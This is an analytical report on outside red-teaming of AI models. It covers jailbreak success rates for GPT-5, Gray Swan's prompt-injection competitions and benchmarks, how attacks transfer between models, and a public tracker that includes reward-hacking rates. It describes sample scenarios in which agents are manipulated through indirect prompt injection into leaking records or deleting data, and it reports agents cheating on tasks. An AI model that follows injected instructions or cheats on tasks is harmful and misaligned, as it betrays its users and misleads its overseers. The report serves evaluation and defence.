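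OpenAI's tests clearly understated what GPT-5 could do inside a good hacking system. It is less clear whether OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion about High risk, because XBOW did not test GPT-5 against that threshold. Finding many flaws in web applications is commercially valuable, but it isn't the same as carrying out a whole operation against a defended network.

### Where the 89% came from

The most widely repeated number about GPT-5's safeguards is poorly sourced. VentureBeat wrote in two articles that SPLX and NeuralTrust had found an initial attack success rate of 89% in their tests, and that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching.

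NeuralTrust can't be the source of the 89%, because it published no rate. Jordà tested one harmful objective by hand and succeeded once, in a conversation that moved towards the objective over several turns. This proves the jailbreak was possible. He also wrote that the method made harmful answers more likely, but a test of one objective with no comparison group can't support that claim.

The number must come from SPLX, though SPLX didn't publish it either. The firm ran over 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in three set-ups: with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive), with a basic one, and with one that SPLX's own product had "hardened". It gave the model scores out of 100, where higher is better, and did the same for the older GPT-4o:

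| Set-up | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no system prompt | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5, hardened prompt | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, hardened prompt | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

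Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported failure rates of 89%, 43% and 45% for the three GPT-5 set-ups. Each rate is 100 minus that set-up's overall score (11, 57 and 55).

The subtraction is misleading because the score covers more than the share of attacks that failed. It also covers "business alignment", which includes whether the model refuses tasks outside its domain and avoids promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has no assigned domain and no competitors, so it can hardly pass. SPLX seems to have accepted this later. Its *How Safe Is Anthropic's "Safest" Model?* (2025), published in October, did not test business alignment without a system prompt.

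Without that category, GPT-5's overall score would still be below 14 under any weighting, because it scored 2.26 for security and 13.57 for safety. By SPLX's own criteria, the bare model had very weak protection. But SPLX did not publish how it weighted the categories, how often it tried each scenario or what counted as a pass, so nobody else can tell what "89%" is a percentage of.

SPLX's results also poorly support its sales claim that hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". In the firm's own table, the hardened prompt raised GPT-5's scores for security and business alignment but lowered its safety score from 57.15 to 51.57 and its overall score by two points. GPT-4o did improve greatly with hardening.

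The claimed fall to below 1% has no visible source. VentureBeat cited no document for it. SPLX and NeuralTrust both published on 8 August, one day after the release, so their reports can't contain a result from two weeks later. A quick fix is possible, since developers do patch published jailbreaks, but the claim shouldn't count as evidence of one.

VentureBeat then put the 89% in a table beside a 4.7% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, in a row labelled as single attempts in coding. SPLX had not described its test as a coding test or said that it made only one attempt per scenario. In the same article, VentureBeat warned that tests differ in attack surfaces, attempt counts and success criteria, which is a good reason not to compare the two figures side by side.

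Others reached the opposite verdict on GPT-5. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted Microsoft's claim that its own red team had found GPT-5 to have one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. OpenAI answered SPLX's findings with its results on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. SPLX's technology chief, Ante Gojsalic, suggested that the two companies had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and sells its models, and SPLX sells protection for them, so all three companies had a commercial reason to prefer their own results.

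According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5's biosecurity protections from May 2025 until the August release, using knowledge of how the system was designed. OpenAI strengthened the protections after each round and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. A developer learns much more about a specific defence this way than from a scan of the finished model. But the institute's work covered biological misuse, so it neither confirms nor refutes SPLX's findings about leaked data or harmful content in general.

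### Why attack success rates can't be ranked

The model with the lowest rate in a table of every firm's figures is not necessarily the safest, even if every tester is honest and competent, because a different mix of attacks can reverse the ranking.

Suppose 2% of single-message attacks and 40% of attacks spread over a long conversation succeed against model A. For model B the rates are 10% and 20%. A firm whose attacks are 90% single messages will measure an overall success rate of 5.8% for A and 11% for B, while a firm whose attacks are 80% long conversations will measure 32.4% for A and 18% for B. Both firms measured correctly but disagree about which model is safer. If the first firm tests only A and the second only B, comparing 5.8% with 18% exaggerates the difference on short attacks and hides B's advantage on long ones.

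The same effect appears in real tests. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested several closed frontier models for the technology company Cisco, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The models ranked differently under the two methods, even though the same team ran both.

The set-up of the target can matter as much as the choice of model. In SPLX's test, adding a basic system prompt raised GPT-5's security score by 41 points but lowered GPT-4o's by almost 30. SPLX didn't explain GPT-4o's drop, but it may be because a system prompt gives attackers something new to steal. The prompt narrowed the security gap between the two models from about 80 points to 9, so a comparison of their scores is misleading unless it includes the prompt used.

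Then someone has to decide what counts as success. A model may begin to comply and give useless instructions, or tell a story that only sounds dangerous. Automated judges often have to settle such cases, and their errors go straight into the rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is a report on tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its researchers generated hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, and arranged an independent second judgement of every apparent success. A firm that counts the first judgement will usually report a higher rate on the same transcripts. (Checking only the successes can't catch attacks that the first judge wrongly marked as failures.)

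The rate also depends on the number of attempts and on averaging over different kinds of harm. Promptfoo, another vendor of security tests, ran over 1,600 probes against GPT-5. The model scored 100% in its best categories and 37.78% on requests about improvised explosives, so an average over all categories would depend heavily on how many probes Promptfoo assigned to each. The published percentages fit 45 probes per category, with 17 passes for explosives. If that is right, the explosives score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, even before any comparison with another firm.

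SPLX found that GPT-4o outscored GPT-5 in all three set-ups. This comparison is more informative than either model's score alone because both models faced the same test suite. However, it applies only to SPLX's mix of attacks, and Microsoft reported a different ranking with its own.

### The nearest equivalents in 2026

No 2026 model appears to have gone through the same test at several outside firms, so no published results show how much the outcome depends on who runs the test. The closest cases are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. XBOW and the UK AI Security Institute each tested both models for hacking ability, but they used different methods.

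The institute used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the expert tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. XBOW runs models inside its own agent. According to XBOW (2026), its benchmarks use vulnerable versions of real applications and require the model to find and validate flaws. Because the tests differ, XBOW's success rates can't be compared directly with the institute's.

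The general verdicts do agree. In April, XBOW (2026) called GPT-5.5 a step change in finding vulnerabilities and seemingly comparable to Mythos. In May, the firm's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) called Mythos a major advance, especially when it could read a program's source code. Agreement between such different methods is decent evidence that both models were much better hackers than their predecessors, but it doesn't show which was better.

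Confidentiality can also hide a tester's relationship with a developer. Ziegler revealed in his May article that Anthropic had invited XBOW to assess Mythos about two months earlier. The invitation therefore came before XBOW's April article on GPT-5.5, which said that only "a select few" had seen Mythos and based its comparison on what others were saying. Readers of the April article had no way of knowing that Anthropic had invited XBOW to test Mythos.

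More testers don't necessarily mean more comparable evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but on real use cases rather than a common security test. Outside testers also aren't always independent of one another. The Decoder reports that the institute built its advanced tasks with Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security. If Irregular and the institute reach the same result on a model, their shared work on the tasks may explain some of that agreement.

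## Gray Swan's attack competitions and public test results

Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models and builds its tests from the attacks that work. Carnegie Mellon University professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded the company in 2023. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. In May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had raised $40 million and that 11 recent system cards cited its work.

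The competitions take place on a website called the Arena, which about 15,000 people use. One user, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 each. The attacks are worth much more than that to Gray Swan. Forbes reports that the company uses them to train two products: Shade, an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in a client's system, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

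### From a contest to a private test

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act for a user. The targets were 22 models, some unreleased, from eight developers. Sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out a company they disliked.

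Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to obtain someone else's record. In another, the participant had to make a calendar assistant delete all of its user's events for the year. Some scenarios let participants write to the agent directly, while others allowed only indirect prompt injection, such as through a web page or a search result.

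Gray Swan judged each attempt with a program that checked which tools the agent had called, a vote among three language models, or both. Participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the institute. Some false successes still got through. In one scenario, the agent was not allowed to speak French, and a participant passed by getting it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times.

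Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually failed in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

Gray Swan then turned the successful attacks into a permanent test called ART (Agent Red Teaming). It applied a stricter judge and kept up to five attacks for each combination of the 22 models and 44 scenarios. This left 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination must have had close to five. The researchers ran these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attack made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the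 model. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because each ART attack had already worked at least once. Gray Swan planned to run ART as a private leaderboard, since developers could otherwise train their models on the attacks.

A second competition in late 2025 was harder for the attackers. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated this contest at least five times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),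 published by the AI developer Reflection.

These percentages are better for ranking models within one contest than for estimating real risk. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would rarely have this information. But each attack had only one turn to work, so participants couldn't adapt to the agent's reply in the same conversation. The ranking looks fairly solid, since 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models and the order stayed largely stable throughout.

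A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its position in that ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than the model's capability.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Attacks developed on one company's model often work on another's. This is the best evidence that a tester with several clients can use what it learns from one to help the rest.

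After the spring 2025 competition, Gray Swan's researchers took the attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also describes one attack that participants could reuse by replacing only the harmful request. It succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on models from both Cohere and Meta.

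Dziemian and colleagues measured this more fully. They took 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition and ran them on all 13 models and two others:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
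| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The difference was clearest on Sonnet 4.5, where 1% of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus. A tester with limited time should therefore start with attacks that have already beaten the most robust model available.

It also means developers have unequal reasons to share attacks. A company with a weak model could learn a lot from attacks on Opus, while Anthropic would learn almost nothing about Opus from attacks on Qwen. The companies with the most useful attacks therefore have the least to gain from a swap. An outside tester that already works for both companies can avoid this problem.

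The 44–81% figure warrants some caution, partly because it rests on only 44 attacks. Opus failed in just 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, and these may be the scenarios in which every model is weakest. If so, the attacks seem strong partly because the targets were easy. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, so some attacks may have been designed to work on several models from the start. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded, as one would expect from systems whose answers vary by chance.

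Even with these caveats, some weaknesses are clearly common to several developers' models. The researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If nine companies had each hired their own testers, any one of them could easily have missed this person.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker model trained against one target also succeeded against other frontier models without further training.

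Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only the UK and US government institutes receive the full data. Google, for example, would not get the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, although they are probably among the most useful for testing Gemini.

Gray Swan, however, keeps everything and trains Shade on attacks from the Arena. A developer that hires Gray Swan to run Shade can therefore benefit from attacks on its rivals' models without seeing them. This is probably easier to arrange through public contests than through private contracts, under which new findings are supposed to stay with the client that paid for them. But the transfer experiments measured only whether attacks carry over, not whether the developers that benefited then built safer models.

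### What people find that fixed tests miss

Competitions are slower and more expensive than running a published list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a list is good enough. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They then used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response to the results, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

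The results for GPT-5 Mini show that a fixed test can make a vulnerable model look secure. One well-known attack template failed every time, both against the model without any added defence and with each of seven defences. An automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the set-up.

The team also held a competition for people, with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. HackAPrompt, another organiser of such contests, ran it. People and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common:

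| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack template | None |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The best individual beat the automated search by only about two scenarios. Two other people tried all 29, and both did worse than the search. The advantage over the search therefore came from having many participants, because one person's idea could succeed where everyone else's had failed. This supports open competitions more than hiring one or two experts.

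The comparison also somewhat favored the human participants. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues thought several independent runs would improve the search's results considerably. Automated attackers have probably also improved since 2025, partly because companies such as Gray Swan train them on human attacks.

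The same study shows why a contest's average success rate needs careful reading. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, but 23.8% succeeded when it was protected by a filter called PromptGuard. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned something in between, since it is hard to see how the filter could have made the model so much easier to attack. A contest usually shows whether anyone broke a model more clearly than it shows how often attacks succeed.

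Claude Opus 4.5 may be another example of people finding what an automated attacker missed. In a computer-use test reported by VentureBeat, Gray Swan's Shade failed to break the model in 200 attempts. In the late-2025 competition, computer use was the model's weakest area, where 1.1% of attacks succeeded. However, the two tests used different scenarios, and Opus had extended thinking on for Shade's attacks and off for the competition, so the human attackers may not account for all of the difference.

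### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Shade's attempts on Opus 4.5 also show how success rates grow when an attacker keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, which cites Anthropic's system card, the rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. (The article attributes the 4.7% to coding tasks in one paragraph and to Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark in the next, so it is unclear which test produced the figures.)

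If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} \approx 38\%$$

This is fairly close to the observed 33.6%. For a hundred attempts, the same formula gives over 99%, but the observed rate was 63.0%.

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. The 4.7% is an average over all of them. Attacks succeed on the easy scenarios within the first few attempts, so further attempts on those add nothing to the total. Each new attempt on the remaining hard scenarios has a much smaller chance of success than 4.7%.

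A simple model fits the figures well. Suppose that no attack ever works in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance. The average for a single attempt is then still 4.7%:

| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario | 37% of scenarios unbreakable | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The real scenarios surely don't fall into two neat groups, and the model's values were chosen to match the observations, but the general result doesn't depend on either. If scenario $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of being broken per attempt and the average chance is $\bar{p}$, the average of $(1-p_i)^n$ over the scenarios is never smaller than $(1-\bar{p})^n$. For a given average, differences between scenarios can therefore only reduce the share broken within $n$ independent attempts.

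The attempts also may not have been independent, for example if Shade kept rewording the same ineffective attack. Three published figures aren't enough to distinguish this from differences between scenarios.

A developer can't estimate the danger from a persistent attacker by applying the formula to the single-attempt rate. Here, that would have overestimated the hundred-attempt rate by more than 33 percentage points. The 4.7% single-attempt rate isn't very reassuring either, because a persistent attacker got through in most scenarios. Publishing the rates for several numbers of attempts, along with a breakdown by type of scenario, would be most useful. If a few types account for most of the failures, a developer can restrict those uses first.

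The VentureBeat table that compares this 4.7% with the 89% for GPT-5 also lists a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 after 200 attempts. The 0% comes from a separate computer-use test, so it doesn't show that the model became safer as attacks continued.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that compares models from competing developers. Irregular's published account of GPT-6 Astra had compared it only with another OpenAI model. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and run them on new releases, and the company has promised to publish every result.

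Some of the benchmarks measure safeguards against misuse, and others measure how agents behave during ordinary work. One of the latter is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task or get a good score without doing what the user wanted. The table combines figures from the website with others reported by iAfrica and by Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lower is better throughout:

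| Benchmark | What the percentage means | Some lower results | Some higher results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Chance that the model is compromised within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
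| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% | Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% | Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |

No developer did best on every test. Google has the two best results for prompt injection, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs. A company that wants an agent to read strangers' emails should look at different rows from one that wants an agent to write software unsupervised.

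The rows also use different numbers of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% is for 15 attacks and Astra's 1.4% on chemical misuse is for one, so Astra's figure is less impressive than it looks. iAfrica reports that the tracker's results showed chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan still relies on competitions to supply attacks for its tests. In the latest one, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke a model. The overall rate was 3.4% in the spring 2025 competition, but the drop is poor evidence of progress because the models, tasks and participants had all changed.

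### How far to trust the tracker

Like Irregular, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are realistic, whether the judge made mistakes, or whether the test happens to suit one company's models. Anyone may reuse the data behind the charts, but this only helps them check the arithmetic. Nick Winter, a senior vice president at Gray Swan, told Fakti.bg that the field needs evidence that "can be verified and challenged", a standard the tracker doesn't yet meet on its private questions.

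The competitions are somewhat more open. Dziemian and colleagues published the software and scenarios from the late-2025 contest, so other researchers can inspect the tasks and test their own attacks on them. The team withheld most of the attacks but released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model.

Private questions don't put all developers in the same position either, because those that take part in the competitions receive successful attacks on their own models and can train against them. If the tracker uses similar attacks, these developers may score better than one that has never taken part. Some of that improvement would be real, because their models would resist attacks that people actually use, but some might disappear as soon as an attacker tried something new, as happened to the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

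According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan funds the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. This should stop a developer from vetoing a bad result, an advantage over private tests whose publication the client must approve. But much of Gray Swan's business comes from the firms it rates. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers private red teaming, comparisons with other companies' models, and findings they can cite when they release a model. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

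The published rankings don't show any obvious favouritism towards customers. OpenAI's model did best on reward hacking, but Google and xAI, which Forbes also lists as customers, had the two worst results mentioned in news reports. Google then did best on prompt injection. Bias in the choice of what to test or how to define cheating would be harder to spot.

Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks but doesn't seem to have received favorable treatment, since its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst prompt-injection score and was the easiest model to break in the November competition. The day after the launch, however, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of the same model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan had modified this version. If so, the company was grading its own work with its own private test, and a good score would be hard for anyone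 else to confirm.

Gray Swan also sells safety training to developers of open-weight models, which generally did worse than closed models on prompt injection. Kolter told reporters that companies hosting such a model themselves want to know it has reasonable alignment built in. That is a fair reason to publish the scores, but publishing them also promotes Gray Swan's training.

One method Gray Swan promotes for this training is circuit breakers, which its founders helped develop. Nasr and colleagues included it among the 12 defences they tested and broke it for every request in a standard set of harmful requests. The version on sale today may well be stronger, but the result is a good reason to have someone other than the seller test it.

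Gray Swan could answer much of this without making its questions public. The UK and US government institutes, which already receive its full competition data, could rerun a random sample of the tracker's private tests, including those on the Cygnet version, and publish how closely their results matched. Gray Swan could also release old questions after replacing them, so that researchers could at least check how good the earlier tests were.

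## Smaller developers that buy in their adversarial testing

Few developers outside the largest laboratories have named the firms that attack their models. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, has named two, Cinder and Alice. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, also uses Alice. IBM, a giant company but a minor model developer, pays hackers through the security firm HackerOne to attack its Granite models. Neither Mistral nor Poolside, which makes coding models, appears to have named an outside security firm, although Mistral has promised to assess the models it hosts, for example through red teaming.

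Black Forest Labs, Cohere and IBM mostly bought tests of their safeguards. None of them describes hiring an outsider to measure how well its models can hack, which is Irregular's main service.

### What Cinder found in FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the best-documented case. The company releases the weights of its FLUX.2 models, so it can't recall every copy if someone finds a flaw later. Before releasing FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters, and four smaller "klein" models, with 4 to 9 billion, it asked Cinder to test them for outputs showing sexual images of children or intimate images of people who had not consented to them.

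Cinder attacked early, intermediate and final checkpoints. Prompts asked for forbidden images either openly or in disguise, and some tests started from an uploaded picture. People then judged the results. They also recorded how the model had avoided producing a forbidden image, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image, to help Black Forest Labs refine its training.

Black Forest Labs retrained the models over several rounds, and vulnerabilities fell by 77% to 98% between the earlier checkpoints and release. When Cinder ran the same evaluation on popular open-weight models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, it found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as in the five FLUX.2 models. Cinder therefore tested Black Forest Labs' models again after the fixes, and the public record doesn't show an equivalent retest for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

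Black Forest Labs published its rates of forbidden images only as a share of the rate for the worst model in the comparison, Hunyuan Image 3.0. If, hypothetically, that model produced a forbidden image for 80% of prompts, a tenth of its rate would be 8%, but if it did so for 20%, a tenth would be 2%. The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts, but only models that could both create images from text and alter uploaded ones faced both kinds of attack. Black Forest Labs didn't say whether Cinder wrote new prompts for the final checkpoints. If it reused the old ones, the models may have improved partly because their developer had trained against those attacks.

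The klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities, which is welcome because they will probably run on the most home computers. This could be partly because they are less capable, since a small model may fail to produce a complicated image even if it hasn't been trained to refuse.

The largest gap concerns what users do after downloading a model. Anyone with the weights can retrain it to undo the protections. Black Forest Labs acknowledged that the evaluation couldn't directly measure resistance to this, though the company expects its built-in protections to make retraining harder. Later tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but someone who runs FLUX.2 at home to make such images is unlikely to turn moderation on.

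Alice's work for the same developer is much less well documented. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) reports that its experts wrote hundreds of prompts, that checkpoints without safety training were susceptible, and that Black Forest Labs used the findings in retraining. It gives no success rates and doesn't name the releases. Grove Ventures (2025), an investor in Alice, described the work in October 2025. Publishing what each firm found on the same model would help Black Forest Labs show how much a result depends on the tester.

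### What Cohere and IBM bought

Cohere's models support more than 100 languages, many of which traditional abuse-detection systems don't cover. According to Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), Cohere's head of AI safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, lacked the time and resources to build the necessary expertise in-house. Alice attacks specific features and new releases of Cohere's and supplies a continuing feed of annotated risky prompts.

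The one published result is that Cohere's "time to mitigation" fell by 38% within three months. This measures how fast Cohere responds to problems and is weak evidence of how safe its models became. The figure is also old, since the testing firm had already published it under its former name, ActiveFence, which it dropped in January 2026.

According to its safety framework (Cohere, 2025), Cohere also hires an independent firm, which it doesn't name, to try to break into its containers (the software packages in which customers install its models) before each significant release. This is conventional penetration testing, and a model in a secure container can still be easy to jailbreak.

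IBM pays per successful attack, offering up to $100,000 in total to researchers invited by HackerOne who could jailbreak Granite while a separate filter, Granite Guardian, was running. It kept the filter on because it wanted attacks that would work against the set-up it recommends to business customers.

Before the programme began, IBM reported that jailbreaks against Granite with the filter succeeded 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,300 attempts, on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The success of Nasr and colleagues against defences with similarly good scores suggests that it was still sensible to pay people to try.

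IBM planned to turn successful attacks into synthetic training data for later versions of Granite. The announcements by IBM and HackerOne contain no results because they came out before testing started. No count of jailbreaks, payments or retests seems to have been published since, so there is no public evidence that the programme made Granite safer.

### Models that firms tested uninvited

Security firms can test a publicly downloadable model without the developer's invitation. In January 2025, Cisco attacked DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, with 50 prompts from HarmBench and reported that all 50 succeeded. Fifty is a small sample, but chance can't explain much of the result. If the true success rate had been 94%, all 50 attacks would have succeeded less than 5% of the time ($0.94^{50} \approx 4.5\%$). The sample was too small to show which kinds of harm R1 handled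 worst, though it evidently handled all of them badly.

The other well-known case is Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025), which covered Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, two Mistral models that accept text and images. According to The AI Track's *Mistral AI Models Under Fire for Generating Harmful Content*, 68% of Enkrypt's harmful prompts succeeded, and Pixtral-Large was 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material about the sexual exploitation of children.

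The 68% is more useful than the "60 times" ratio, which depends as much on how rarely the comparison models failed as on how often Pixtral did. No success rate can exceed 100%, so the comparison models must have failed on at most 1.7% of those prompts. In a test of 200 prompts, that would be at most three failures, and one more or fewer would change the ratio substantially.

Both firms sell protection for AI systems, so they had a commercial reason to publish alarming results. In its report, Enkrypt recommended rigorous red teaming, further safety training and continuous monitoring. But a developer can't suppress a test it didn't commission. An uninvited tester usually has to work without the developer's help, and nothing obliges the developer to fix the flaws found or the tester to test again.

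Both models are now old, but later tests have found related problems. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the language and vision models it evaluated became substantially less safe under attack, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. Models from large developers therefore have this weakness too, though its severity varies a lot.

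Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, with Claude Opus 4.8. In some cases the visible answer was harmless but the model's written reasoning contained the secret or forbidden content. A benchmark that scores only the answer would pass these cases. Ubicloud recommends adding a guardrail. Opus 4.8 helped run and write the study and was also its standard of comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker also found open-weight models generally weaker against prompt injection.

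In November 2026, Alice announced that half of all outputs from 14 image generators were unsafe in a test with 1,510 adversarial prompts. Alice sells testing to at least one developer of image generators.

### The argument for relying on a shared tester

The economic argument starts from the cost of inventing attacks. A tester has to employ specialists who develop new attacks and replace the ones that developers have patched, and this costs about the same whether it has one client or twenty. If the cost is $F$ a year and $n$ clients share it equally, each pays $F/n$. Each client also pays $v$ for every round of tests on its own model. For $r$ rounds a year, the total per client is

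$$\frac{F}{n} + rv$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six specialists cost $1.2 million a year, that a round of tests costs $50,000, and that ten clients share one tester:

| Rounds of tests per year | Own team | Share of an outside tester | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,250,000 | $170,000 | 86% |
| 8 | $1,600,000 | $520,000 | 68% |

The saving is large in both cases, but it comes entirely from the attacks. Running them on a new version of the model costs the client the same $50,000 each time. A small company that needs to cut its bill will therefore be tempted to skip retests. (The table also assumes that the tester passes on all its savings, which a profitable firm won't.)

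Few actual prices are available. IBM's $100,000 is a cap on payments for successful attacks, and hackers who fail in effect work for nothing. By Chris Canal's estimate to Axios, $100,000 would buy only one or two serious unpublished software flaws for a test of hacking ability. Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition is a better example of shared costs. Its $171,800 in prizes covered 22 models, or about $7,800 per model, excluding staff and computing costs.

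A small developer also gets attack knowledge that would take it years to collect. Alice worked for social platforms before it tested AI models, and it has seen how abusers disguise requests in many languages. Gray Swan's experiments showed that successful attacks on one company's model often work on another's, so a small client can benefit from its tester's work on much stronger models.

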